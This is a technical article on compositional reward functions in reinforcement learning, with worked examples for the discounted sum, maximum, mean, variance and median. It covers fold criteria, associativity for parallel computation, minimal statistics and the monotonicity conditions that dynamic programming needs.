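# Compositional reward functions in reinforcement learning: when a trajectory's return can be built from per-step values

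## Returns, step values and what it means for a return to decompose

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical scores for what it does. The scores usually arrive one step at a time, and the agent tries to maximize their total. But many goals concern a whole run of behaviour, such as the narrowest link on a network route or the best compound found in a drug search. A reward function is compositional if one can build the score of the whole run from the scores of its steps by applying the same rule repeatedly. Addition is by far the most common rule. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, describe the objective in reinforcement learning as almost always cumulative. "Compositional" here refers to steps in time, not to combining several tasks or reward functions, as in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025).

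### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The model has two states, high and low battery charge. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go home to recharge. After each action the environment returns a next state and a number, which is 1 for every can and −3 if the battery runs flat and the robot has to be rescued. This number is usually called the reward. "Step value" means the same thing, and makes plain that the number belongs to a single transition, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that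 follows.

The response can be random. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with step value $r$ is written $p(s', r \mid s, a)$. The process is Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's chapter treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world. The state must include every aspect of the past that affects the future. If a description of the robot leaves out something that matters, we can add it. We later use the same fix for objectives that depend on the past.

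A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory. Trajectories are finite unless stated otherwise.

The return is the single number that scores a whole trajectory. The textbook starts from a broad definition, "some specific function of the reward sequence", and only then turns to particular functions. The simplest is the sum of all the step values. For a task without an end the sum can be infinite (an agent that receives 1 at every step is already enough), and so the book mostly works with the discounted sum

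$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the step value that follows the action at time $t$, and $G_t$ is the return from time $t$ onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next step value counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant step values count for more. One of several reasons for discounting is that it keeps infinite sums finite.

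Everything after the first term of that formula has a common factor $\gamma$. Taking it out leaves the same formula again, started one step later:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}, \qquad G_T = 0,$$

where $T$ is the time at which the trajectory ends. Suppose the robot collects 2 cans in its first period, then 5, then 1, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The quickest way to the return is to start at the end. The last step alone is worth 1. The last two are worth 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, and all three are worth 2 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 7.31. At no point does one need to look back at the individual numbers: the 5.9 holds all that matters about the last two steps.

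### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so a single return is not yet a measure of how good a policy is. The measure is an average. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there. Richard Bellman noted in 1957, as van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) recount in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, that these expected values have a recursive form of their own. The derivation takes three lines:

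$$\begin{aligned} v_\pi(s) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\,] \\ &= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1} = s'\,]\,\big] \\ &= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes the recursion for the return into the expectation. The second line averages over the action, drawn from the policy, and then over the next state and step value, drawn from the environment. This step relies on the Markov property, by which the expected return from a known next state $s'$ does not depend on how the agent reached it. It also relies on the linearity of expectation, by which the expectation of $r + \gamma G$ is $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the expectation of $G$. The third line replaces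 the inner expectation with the value of $s'$.

Suppose the robot collects 2 cans in its first period. With probability one half it then collects 5 and then 1 in the next two periods, and with probability one half the shift ends after the first. The two possible returns are 7.31 and 2, with an average of 4.655. The Bellman equation gives the same figure without listing trajectories: 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 5.9 + ½ × 0) = 4.655. This saves little work when there are only two trajectories, but twenty steps with a coin toss at each produce about a million, and the equation still requires only one average per state.

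With finitely many states, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations, one for each state, and the value function is its only solution. Sutton and Barto solve it for a five-by-five grid on which the agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Moves from the centre square earn no reward, so its value is 0.9 times the average of its neighbours' values. Those are 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which gives 0.675, or 0.7 after rounding, as in the book. On another square, every action earns a reward of 10 but moves the agent to the far edge, where it tends to bump into the wall and lose points. That square's value is therefore 8.8, less than the immediate reward.

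### Replacing the sum with another rule

Nothing in the backwards calculation of 7.31 depended on addition as such. It needed a number to start from and a rule for putting one more step value in front. Call the rule an aggregator and write it $f(r, v)$, where $r$ is the step value of the first transition and $v$ is the return of everything after it. Call the starting number $v_0$, the return of the empty trajectory. A return $u$ decomposes through $f$ if

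$$u(\,) = v_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_T) = f\big(r_1,\; u(r_2, \ldots, r_T)\big)$$

for every trajectory. For the discounted sum, $f(r, v) = r + \gamma v$ and $v_0 = 0$. For the maximum, $f(r, v) = \max(r, v)$.

Such alternatives have practical uses. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, mention network routing, where the bandwidth of a path is the smallest bandwidth along it, and finance, where investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the mean of its gains divided by their standard deviation. The choice of rule also changes which behaviour scores higher. The robot's shift of 2, 5, 1 scores higher than a shorter shift of 3, 3 under the sum (8 against 6), the maximum (5 against 3) and the product (10 against 9), but lower under the mean and the minimum.

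For the mean, however, one needs the number of steps in the remainder as well as its return. The remainder 5, 1 has a mean of 3, and putting a 2 in front of it gives (2 + 2 × 3)/3 = 8/3, which requires knowing that the 3 covers two steps. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers such cases. It uses a statistic, which is one or more numbers from which the return can be computed. The definition consists of an initial value for the statistic, a function that updates it with one more step value, and a final function that turns it into the return. For the mean, the statistic is a count and a sum, and the final function divides the sum by the count.

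The table shows nine returns for the sequence 2, 5, 1, each computed from the last step to the first. Nägele and colleagues list the product among their objectives, and Tang and colleagues give rules for most of the others. The numbers are a worked example.

| Return | Statistic | Starting value | Aggregator or update, for step value r | After 1, after 5, after 2 | Return of 2, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
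| Sum | the return v itself | 0 | r + v | 1, 6, 8 | 8 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | v itself | 0 | r + 0.9v | 1, 5.9, 7.31 | 7.31 |
| Maximum | v itself | −∞ | max(r, v) | 1, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.9 | v itself | −∞ | max(r, 0.9v) | 1, 5, 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | v itself | +∞ | min(r, v) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Product | v itself | 1 | r × v | 1, 5, 10 | 10 |
| Mean | count n, sum s | (0, 0) | (n + 1, s + r) | (1, 1), (2, 6), (3, 8) | s/n = 8/3 |
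| Range | maximum m, minimum l | (−∞, +∞) | (max(r, m), min(r, l)) | (1, 1), (5, 1), (5, 1) | m − l = 4 |
| Variance | count n, sum s, sum of squares q | (0, 0, 0) | (n + 1, s + r, q + r²) | (1, 1, 1), (2, 6, 26), (3, 8, 30) | q/n − (s/n)² = 26/9 |

If the starting value for a maximum were 0 instead of −∞, the maximum of −3 and −1 would come out as 0, which is not a value in the trajectory. Zeros added at the end of an episode can also cause errors. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* models the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that yields a step value of 0 forever, so that finite and endless tasks can be treated alike. The extra zeros do not change a sum, but they change the product of 2, 5 and 1 from 10 to 0 and pull the mean towards 0. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping the recursion at the terminal state and returning the starting value there.

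They also show where the Bellman equation comes from on this view. A policy in a world without chance generates a list of step values, one per state it visits. The aggregator then consumes the list, one value at a time. Since both processes are recursive and move along the same list, one can merge them and never write the list down. If $\pi$ earns step value $r$ in state $s$ and moves on to $s'$, the result is

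$$v_\pi(s) = f\big(r,\; v_\pi(s')\big), \qquad v_\pi(s) = v_0 \text{ if } s \text{ is terminal}.$$

With $f(r, v) = r + \gamma v$, this is the ordinary Bellman equation without the expectations. With $f(r, v) = \max(r, v)$, it is a Bellman equation for the highest step value still to come. If the return needs a statistic, the same equation holds for the statistic, and the return is computed from it at the end. The equation holds for any aggregator as long as the policy is fixed and nothing is random. The later tests are needed once these conditions are dropped.

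### Three strengths of decomposition

"Decomposes" can mean three things, and it pays to keep them apart because they license different calculations.

A return is recursive on its own scale if some aggregator computes it from only the first step value and the return of the remaining steps. The first six returns in the table are recursive in this sense, but the mean, range and variance are not. A general criterion determines which returns qualify, so there is no need to search for an aggregator by trial and error.

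A return is associative if one can cut a trajectory at any point and compute the return of the whole from the returns of the two segments alone. Every associative return is also recursive, because the first segment may be a single step, but not every recursive return is associative. The sum, maximum, minimum and product are all associative. For example, if the step values are 2, 5, 1, cutting after the 5 gives segments with products 10 and 1, while cutting after the 2 gives segments with products 2 and 5, and both pairs multiply to 10.

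The discounted sum, the standard case, is recursive but not associative, because the discount on a later segment depends on the length of the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single step of 5 has a return of 5, and so does the two-step segment 0.5, 5, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. If a step worth 1 follows, the total is 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 after the single step and 5 + 0.81 = 5.81 after the two-step segment, so no rule that uses only the segments' returns can produce both totals.

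One extra number repairs this. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, represent each segment by a pair $(a, g)$, where $a$ is the discount accumulated over the segment and $g$ its discounted return, and combine pairs by

$$(a, g) \bullet (a', g') = (a a',\; g + a g').$$

A single step with value $r$ is the pair $(\gamma, r)$, and the empty segment is $(1, 0)$. In the running example, joining the first two steps gives (0.9, 2) • (0.9, 5) = (0.81, 6.5), and adding the third gives (0.729, 7.31). Joining the last two steps first gives (0.81, 5.9), and adding the first step in front gives the same (0.729, 7.31). The operation is associative and has (1, 0) as its neutral element, so these pairs form a monoid.

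Returns can be computed faster when the operation that combines steps is associative. A recursive calculation has to wait for the result from the remaining steps before it can include the next one, so a thousand steps need a thousand operations in sequence. With an associative operation, a computer can combine neighbouring pairs of steps simultaneously, then combine the results, and so on. Given enough processors, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Morad and colleagues timed this method on a graphics processor and found that it computed discounted returns about three orders of magnitude faster than the usual loop over episodes. Associativity is a stronger condition than is needed to decide whether an agent can optimise an objective, because the Bellman equation requires only recursion.

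In the weakest sense, a return decomposes if one can compute it from some statistic of the step values. Every return meets this definition, because the statistic could be the complete list of step values. The definition excludes some returns only if the statistic must stay small however long the trajectory becomes. Two numbers are enough for the mean or the range, and three for the variance, while the k-th largest step value takes a buffer of k numbers. Nägele and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which always works if its state holds the full history, but the state then grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory.

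### Four questions for any objective

We can ask four questions about an objective defined over whole trajectories. Their order matters because each question after the first depends on the answer to the one before.

1. **Can one compute it step by step?** Either an aggregator works on the return's own scale, or a statistic of modest size does. If neither exists, there is no useful Bellman equation to write down.

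2. **Does the best plan have a best remainder?** Planning methods save work by keeping the best continuation from each state and throwing the others away. That is safe if a better remainder never makes the whole trajectory worse, in which case the aggregator is monotone. The product fails as soon as a step value is negative. A remainder worth 5 beats a remainder worth 1, but with −2 in front the totals are −10 and −2, and the order has flipped.

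3. **Does this survive uncertainty?** For the discounted sum, averaging and aggregating can change places, and the derivation of the Bellman equation relied on it. Other aggregators give no such guarantee. Put a step value of 2 in front of a remainder that is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected maximum is 3, the average of 2 and 4. The maximum of 2 and the expected remainder is only 2.

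4. **If not, what memory would repair it?** An aggregator works backwards from the end, but an agent has to act forwards, with the past behind it and the rest still open. Nägele and colleagues give a two-step example in which the agent should maximise the expected minimum of its rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 by chance, and the best second action is different in the two cases. An agent whose state omits the first reward cannot choose correctly both times, and adding that one number to the state is enough to put it right.

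## Testing whether a return can be computed one step at a time

Functional programming gives an exact answer to the first of these questions. In that field, a fold is a function that processes a list from the last item to the first, applying the same rule at each item. An aggregator does this to a list of step values. Programmers usually showed that a function was a fold by guessing the rule and checking it, but a failed guess didn't rule out a fold, because another rule might have worked. *When is a function a fold or an unfold?* (Gibbons, Hutton and Altenkirch, 2001) gives a condition for being a fold that involves only the function itself.

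### The equal-remainders criterion

A return $u$ is recursive on its own scale if and only if, for every step value $r$ and all remainders $x$ and $y$,

$$u(x) = u(y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u(r, x) = u(r, y).$$

In words, two remainders with equal returns must still have equal returns after the same step goes in front of both.

One direction of the proof is short. If an aggregator $f$ exists and $u(x) = u(y)$, then $u(r, x) = f(r, u(x)) = f(r, u(y)) = u(r, y)$.

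Conversely, suppose the condition holds. We can then build the aggregator $f$. For each $r$ and $v$, we take any remainder $x$ whose return is $v$, put $r$ in front of it, and let $f(r, v)$ be the return of the resulting trajectory. By the condition, every remainder with return $v$ gives the same value, so $f$ is well defined. If no remainder has return $v$, then $f(r, v)$ is never used and can be anything. By construction, applying $f$ repeatedly, starting from the return of the empty trajectory, computes $u$.

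This proves that an aggregator exists but gives no formula for it. If the step values are whole numbers, one can find a suitable $x$ by searching through all finite lists until one has return $v$. Gibbons (1996) uses the same search for a related proof in *The Third Homomorphism Theorem*. Weber and Caldwell, in *Constructively Characterizing Fold and Unfold*, narrow the criterion to cases where one can construct the aggregator. The missing formula rarely matters for the returns people use in practice, because it is easy to find once one knows that it exists.

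The criterion also applies to the empty remainder, so it can be used to detect bad starting values, such as 0 for the maximum. With that starting value, the empty remainder and the remainder [0] have equal returns, but putting −3 in front of each gives trajectories with different maximums, −3 and 0. Choosing a starting value that no other trajectory can have as its return always avoids this problem.

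### Searching for a violating pair

A return is not recursive on its own scale if two remainders have the same return but putting the same step in front of each gives different returns. The mean fails this way. The remainders [3] and [3, 3] both have a mean of 3, but with a 0 in front their means are 1.5 and 2. An aggregator $f$ would need $f(0, 3)$ to equal both numbers, so no aggregator exists for the mean.

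The table gives a violating pair for each of six returns. The last example, the sum rounded down to a whole number, comes from Gibbons and colleagues, and the other pairs are illustrations. The Sharpe ratio is again the mean divided by the standard deviation.

| Return | Two remainders with equal returns | Step in front | Returns afterwards | Statistic that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | [3] and [3, 3], both 3 | 0 | 1.5 and 2 | count, sum |
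| Range | [1] and [5], both 0 | 1 | 0 and 4 | maximum, minimum |
| Variance | [1] and [5], both 0 | 1 | 0 and 4 | count, sum, sum of squares |
| Sharpe ratio | [1, 3] and [2, 6], both 2 | 2 | 2.45 and 1.77 | count, sum, sum of squares |
| Second-largest value | [5, 3] and [4, 3], both 3 | 6 | 5 and 4 | the two largest values |
| Sum, rounded down | [0.3] and [0.6], both 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | the unrounded sum |

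A computer can search for violations in an unfamiliar return. Given a few step values, it lists every sequence of up to three or four steps and groups the sequences by return. It then puts each step value in front of every sequence in a group and checks whether the resulting returns differ. Trying several leading steps helps because some can hide a violation. For example, putting a 1 in front of [1] and [5] gives ranges of 0 and 4, but putting a 3 in front gives a range of 2 both times. Using whole numbers or exact fractions also helps, since rounding errors can break a genuine tie or create a false one.

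Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that a return can be computed one step at a time. The tenth-largest step value, defined as −∞ when there are fewer than ten steps, passes every test with remainders of up to eight steps, because adding one step in front still gives at most nine values. It fails when remainders of nine steps are tested. An unsuccessful search is therefore a reason to try for a proof, by writing out $u(r, x)$ and checking whether $x$ enters only through $u(x)$. For the sum, $u(r, x) = r + u(x)$, which proves that it can be computed one step at a time.

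The criterion also applies to objectives that depend on states and actions. The list then holds transitions instead of numbers, and the test compares only remainders that can follow the same transition, which makes it easier to pass. For example, the mean passes if every episode lasts exactly ten steps and the state includes a clock. Any two remainders that can follow the same transition then have the same length, so if their means are equal, their sums are too. The aggregator uses the clock to find the number of steps $k$ left after the current one, and computes $f = (r + kv)/(k + 1)$.

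### Repairing a failure with a larger statistic

A return that fails this test may still be computable from a statistic that passes it. The statistic must determine the return and satisfy the equal-remainders condition in place of $u$. One can usually find it by writing down the new return and checking what else is needed to compute it.

To compute the mean one step at a time, we also need the number of steps. If the remaining $n$ steps have mean $m$, including the current reward $r$ gives a new mean of $(r + nm)/(n + 1)$.

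The variance needs one more round. If the remainder has variance $v$, the variance after a leading $r$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,v + \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(r - m)^2.$$

This formula also uses $n$ and $m$, which we already know how to update. In the running example of 2, 5, 1, the remainder 5, 1 has $n = 2$, $m = 3$ and $v = 4$. Adding the 2 in front gives a variance of 8/3 + 2/9 = 26/9, the same as we get from the count, the sum and the sum of squares. Tang and colleagues list both versions. The one with the running mean is less prone to rounding error when step values are large, because the other subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers.

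The Sharpe ratio requires no additional values, because it depends only on the mean and the variance. For 2, 5, 1 it is (8/3)/√(26/9), or about 1.57. Updating the second-largest value also requires the largest. In the table's violating pair, the remainders [5, 3] and [4, 3] have the same second-largest value, but after a leading 6 is added, it becomes 5 for the first and 4 for the second. In general, computing the $k$-th largest value requires keeping the $k$ largest in a buffer and replacing the smallest whenever a larger value arrives.

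The complete list always passes the test, because two different remainders then never have equal statistics. Gibbons and colleagues make the same point about any function whose output determines the list. The important question is therefore how small a statistic can be and still pass.

### The smallest statistic

There is a smallest statistic for every return, and one can describe it without any ingenuity. Call two remainders $x$ and $y$ equivalent if no prefix can tell them apart, that is, if

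$$u(p, x) = u(p, y) \quad \text{for every sequence of steps } p,$$

including the empty one. This sorts all remainders into groups. The statistic of a remainder is simply the group it belongs to.

This works because putting the same step $r$ in front of two equivalent sequences $x$ and $y$ gives two equivalent sequences. Putting any prefix $p$ before the longer sequences is the same as putting $p$ followed by $r$ before $x$ and $y$, so the two returns are equal. The new group therefore depends only on $r$ and the old group. Sequences in the same group also have the same return, because the prefixes we compare include the empty one.

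No other statistic can be coarser. Suppose a statistic that works has the same value for $x$ and $y$. Updating it with the steps of any prefix $p$ gives the same result for both, and so the same return, which means $x$ and $y$ are equivalent. A statistic that works must therefore take different values on different groups, so it needs at least as many values as there are groups.

For example, the can-collecting robot might score 1 if it has at least two good periods, meaning periods in which it brings back at least five cans, and 0 otherwise. A remainder with one good period and a remainder with none both score 0, but adding a good period in front raises the first score to 1 and leaves the second at 0. The score therefore cannot be computed recursively from the remainder's score alone. It can be computed by tracking whether the remainder has zero, one, or at least two good periods. An unbounded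 count is unnecessary because once there are two good periods, adding any period in front cannot change the score.

The same method shows that computing the mean one step at a time requires both the count and the sum, because two remainders are equivalent exactly when they agree on both. If two remainders have different means, the empty prefix separates them. If they have equal means but differ in count or sum, their counts $n$ and $n'$ must differ. Putting $r$ in front makes the means $(r + s)/(1 + n)$ and $(r + s')/(1 + n')$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the sums. As functions of $r$, these are lines with different slopes, which cross only once, so every $r$ except one separates the remainders.

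Computer scientists know this construction from the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957. The theorem concerns languages, which are sets of words, and finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a word letter by letter and then accept or reject it. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) motivates the idea with an automaton that ends up in different states after reading "bab" and "abb". The automaton doesn't need separate states for them, because whatever letters follow, the two resulting words are either both in the language or both outside it. Two beginnings that meet this condition belong to the same group. A finite automaton can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group.

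Returns differ from this in two ways. An aggregator works from the end of the trajectory, so we group remainders by what can come before them, whereas an automaton reads from the front, so we group beginnings by what can follow. A return can also take many values, not just "accept" and "reject", but a corresponding result still holds. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) shows that every function on words can be computed by a machine that attaches an arbitrary output to each state and has no unnecessary states, though it may have infinitely many states.

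A finite number of groups is too much to ask of most returns. The maximum has finitely many if there are finitely many step values, but even a plain sum of zeros and ones has infinitely many, one for each total. Nobody would call the sum hard to compute on that account. For longer trajectories it is more informative to see how quickly the groups multiply with the number of steps. (Rewards with finitely many groups return later, as finite-memory machines.)

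### The median and the semivariance

For the exact median, the smallest statistic that can be updated one step at a time grows with the number of values. *Lower Bounding the Space Complexity of One-Pass Algorithms* (Gidney, 2014) shows why. Suppose a program has processed the values 2, 3, 5 and 7, and we have only its stored state. We can resume from that state as often as we like, each time adding three values of our choice. If all three are very large, the median of the seven values is 7. If one is very negative and two are very large, the median is 5. With two very negative values it is 3, and with three it is 2. The stored state must therefore contain enough information to recover all four values, though not their order.

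Gidney adds the extra values at the end, but the median ignores order, so we can put them in front instead. The argument works for any number of values, so two remainders of the same length are equivalent only if they contain exactly the same values. The smallest statistic for the median is therefore the complete sorted list. Gidney notes that the same trick works for the mode and for every percentile except the minimum and the maximum.

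Munro and Paterson (1980), in *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage*, give the exact memory needed to find the $K$-th highest of $N$ values in one pass. In their model, each storage location holds one input value, and the only operation is to compare two stored values. When $K$ is at most about half of $N$, the task requires exactly $K + 1$ locations. For a fixed $K$, this is the buffer from the previous table plus room for the new arrival, so the buffer cannot be smaller. For the median, $K$ is half of $N$, so the memory grows in proportion to the trajectory's length.

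There are two ways to get around this bound, but neither suits an agent well. The first is to read the data several times. Munro and Paterson show that two passes reduce the storage for the median to roughly the square root of $N$, and more passes reduce it further. But an agent that receives its rewards as they occur gets only one pass. The second is to accept a small probability of error. If all orders of the input are equally likely, storage proportional to the square root of $N$ is necessary and sufficient for a single pass. Qiao and Zhang (2025) rely on this result to explain why exact methods for the $k$-th largest value need so much memory. But an agent's step values rarely come in random order, since a policy that improves its position over time tends to earn more near the end.

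The semivariance is the average squared shortfall below the mean. Investors use it when they care about losses but not about unusually large gains. The count, sum and sum of squares determine the variance but not the semivariance. For example, the sequences 1, 5, 6 and 2, 3, 7 both have three values, a sum of 12 and a sum of squares of 62. Both have a mean of 4, but the semivariance is 9/3 = 3 for the first and (4 + 1)/3 = 5/3 for the second.

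Adding a fourth or fifth number would not help either. Take a remainder of $n$ step values that add up to 0. Putting a step of value $(n + 1)c$ in front makes the mean of the whole trajectory $c$, for any $c$ we choose. The semivariance times $n + 1$ is then the sum of $(c - x_i)^2$ over all the step values $x_i$ below $c$, plus a known term for the leading step. As $c$ rises, a new square enters the sum each time $c$ passes one of the $x_i$. The semivariances for all possible $c$ therefore determine every value in the remainder, so a statistic from which we can compute them has to contain all those values. For this reason, Tang and colleagues include the median and the semivariance in their method only in approximate form.

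The difficulty comes from measuring the shortfall against the mean, which is unknown until the trajectory is complete. With a fixed target, such as zero gain, a count and a running sum of squared shortfalls are enough. Someone who wants to penalise losses can often accept a fixed target.

### What counts as bounded memory

The median is also easier to compute if step values come from a short list. If the robot finds between 0 and 5 cans in each period, six counters, one for each possible number, hold all the information needed to compute the median, the mode or the semivariance, however long the shift. The memory the counters need grows slowly. After 100 periods they have about 97 million possible combinations, which fit into 27 bits, while the full sequence of 100 numbers takes 259 bits. If the only step values are 0 and 1, a single whole number is enough for the median: the number of ones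 minus the number of zeros.

For real-valued rewards, "a bounded number of numbers" is a slippery idea. Let the step values be whole numbers from 1 to 9, start from 0, and use the update

$$c \;\mapsto\; \frac{r + c}{10}.$$

Processing the sequence 2, 5, 1 from the end, and inserting each value as the first digit after the decimal point, gives 0.1, then 0.51, then 0.251. The final number contains the whole trajectory, so the median or any other statistic can be computed from it. Even a list of arbitrary real numbers can be packed into a single real number by interleaving their digits. If such encodings are allowed, every return has a one-number statistic, and the claim that an objective needs only bounded memory is trivially true.

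One therefore has to rule out such codes, and there are several ways to do it. Munro and Paterson let each location hold only an input value. This works for selecting the $k$-th largest, but it would also forbid a running sum. A more general restriction is to give each number a fixed precision. Ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 decimal digits, so the code above starts to lose steps after the sixteenth. One can also require the statistic to change continuously with the step values. No continuous function maps lists of $n$ real numbers one-to-one into fewer than $n$ numbers, so under this rule the median again needs more numbers as the trajectory gets longer, while the mean and variance still need only two and three. Precision and continuity are the relevant restrictions for a learning agent because it has to estimate the statistic from noisy data, and a small error in 0.251 can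 change the first step value from 2 to 3.

### Cutting a trajectory anywhere

So far, we have computed returns one step at a time from the end of the trajectory to the beginning. If a return can also be computed this way from beginning to end, it is associative, which means we can cut the trajectory at any point and compute the return from the values of the two parts. Richard Bird conjectured this for functions on lists, and Lambert Meertens proved it in 1989. Gibbons wrote up the result, now known as the third homomorphism theorem. The converse also holds, because removing one step from either end is a special case of a cut.

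The proof uses a two-sided version of the equal-remainders criterion. Let $v$ and $x$ be two first segments with equal returns, and let $w$ and $y$ be two second segments with equal returns. A return is associative exactly when this always implies $u(v, w) = u(x, y)$. Now suppose that $u$ works in both directions. Then

$$u(v, w) = u(v, y) = u(x, y).$$

The first equality holds because $w$ and $y$ have equal returns, the same steps precede both, and one can compute $u$ from the right. The second holds because $v$ and $x$ have equal returns, the same steps follow both, and one can compute $u$ from the left.

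As with the original criterion, a rule for combining segments must exist, but it may be a poor one. In Gibbons's example, one can sort a list by inserting items one at a time from either end, so by the theorem one can also sort two halves separately and combine them. The rule given by the proof joins the sorted halves and sorts everything again, which saves no work. Gibbons needs further steps to derive the efficient rule, which merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first remaining items. The same merge combines two segments for the median, whose statistic is a sorted list.

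The discounted sum is not associative because we can compute it one step at a time only by working backward from the last step. Adding a step with reward $r$ after a segment of $n$ steps adds $\gamma^n r$ to the return, and we cannot determine $n$ from the segment's return alone.

The pair that Morad and colleagues use supplies the missing $\gamma^n$, and the reason it works is easiest to see if we think of a segment as a function. Whatever return $v$ the later steps have, a segment with discounted sum $a$ and accumulated discount $c$ turns it into $a + cv$. This is a straight line, and the pair $(a, c)$, here with the sum first, holds its two coefficients. If a segment $(b, d)$ comes next, it turns $v$ into $b + dv$, and the first segment turns that into $a + c(b + dv) = (a + cb) + cdv$. The joint segment is therefore

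$$(a, c)(b, d) = (a + cb,\; cd).$$

Function composition is associative, so this rule is too. A direct check with a third segment $(e, g)$ confirms this, since both ways of placing the brackets give $(a + cb + cde,\; cdg)$. For $0 < \gamma < 1$, the pair is also the smallest statistic that allows a trajectory to be cut anywhere, because both of its values can affect the return. If two segments have different sums, their returns differ when nothing follows. If they have equal sums but different discounts, their returns differ when a step with reward 1 follows.

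The same reasoning applies to the discounted maximum. A segment $(a, c)$ turns $v$ into $\max(a, cv)$, and following it with a segment $(b, d)$ gives the pair $(\max(a, cb),\; cd)$. For 2 followed by 5, this pair is (4.5, 0.81), and appending the 1 leaves the maximum at 4.5.

In the rule for sums, each transition can have its own multiplier, as in any affine aggregator, and the second number in the pair is then the product of the multipliers. A multiplier of 0 excludes everything later from the return, so one can put many episodes end to end in one list, give the last transition of each a multiplier of 0, and compute all their returns at once. Morad and colleagues handle episode boundaries more generally. They give each element a flag that shows whether it starts a new episode, reset the calculation wherever one starts, and prove that this works for every associative operation with a neutral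 element.

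## Checking that the best plan has a best remainder

An aggregator computes the return of one trajectory at a time. To optimise, an agent must also compare trajectories, and with two actions and twenty steps there are about a million plans from a single state. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, avoided comparing them all by using the principle of optimality. Under this principle, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal from the resulting state. If this holds, we can keep the best continuation from each state and discard the others.

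The principle, which Bellman called "intuitive", clearly holds when the return is a sum, but it fails for some other returns that can also be computed step by step.

### Optimising backwards

Suppose that nothing is random, and that action $a$ in state $s$ earns the step value $r(s,a)$ and leads to the state $s'$. Let $f$ be an aggregator with starting value $v_0$, and define

$$V_0(s) = v_0, \qquad V_n(s) = \max_a f\big(r(s,a),\; V_{n-1}(s')\big).$$

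If $f$ is monotone, meaning that $v \le v'$ always implies $f(r,v) \le f(r,v')$, then $V_n(s)$ is the best return of any $n$-step plan from $s$.

The proof is by induction on $n$. For $n = 0$ there is only the empty plan. Now assume the claim for $n-1$ steps, and take any $n$-step plan that starts with action $a$ and continues with the remainder $x$. By assumption $u(x) \le V_{n-1}(s')$, so by monotonicity

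$$f(r, u(x)) \;\le\; f\big(r, V_{n-1}(s')\big) \;\le\; V_n(s).$$

Therefore, no plan can beat $V_n(s)$. A plan attains it by taking the action that gives the maximum and then following a best plan from the next state.

With ten states, two actions and twenty steps, the calculation applies the aggregator 400 times. It also gives a best action for every state and every number of steps left.

Only the first half of the proof uses monotonicity. If $f$ is not monotone, $V_n(s)$ is still the return of a real plan, so backward optimisation never overstates the optimal return, though it may miss a better plan.

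Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, prove a version of this theorem that also covers problems where no plan is best. They need one more condition, which limits how much a small improvement in the remainder can raise the total. Without this condition, a monotone aggregator can give the wrong total. Suppose the remainders from some state can score 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on but never 1, and the aggregator gives 1 if the remainder scores at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Applying this aggregator to the limit of the scores, which is 1, gives a total of 1, but every actual plan earns 0. This cannot happen with finitely many plans.

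We can also state the test without mentioning an aggregator. For every step $r$ and all remainders $x$ and $y$,

$$u(x) \ge u(y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u(r, x) \ge u(r, y).$$

This condition implies the equal-remainders criterion. If $x$ and $y$ have equal returns, the implication holds in both directions, so they still have equal returns after we put $r$ in front of each. A return that meets the condition therefore has a monotone aggregator. The computer search for violating pairs works here too, except that it checks whether remainders sorted by return stay in order.

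Tang and colleagues describe Cui and Yu's method as a special case of their own, in which the recursion runs on the original reward scale and the aggregator preserves order, the two properties this test combines.

### How the mean reverses an order

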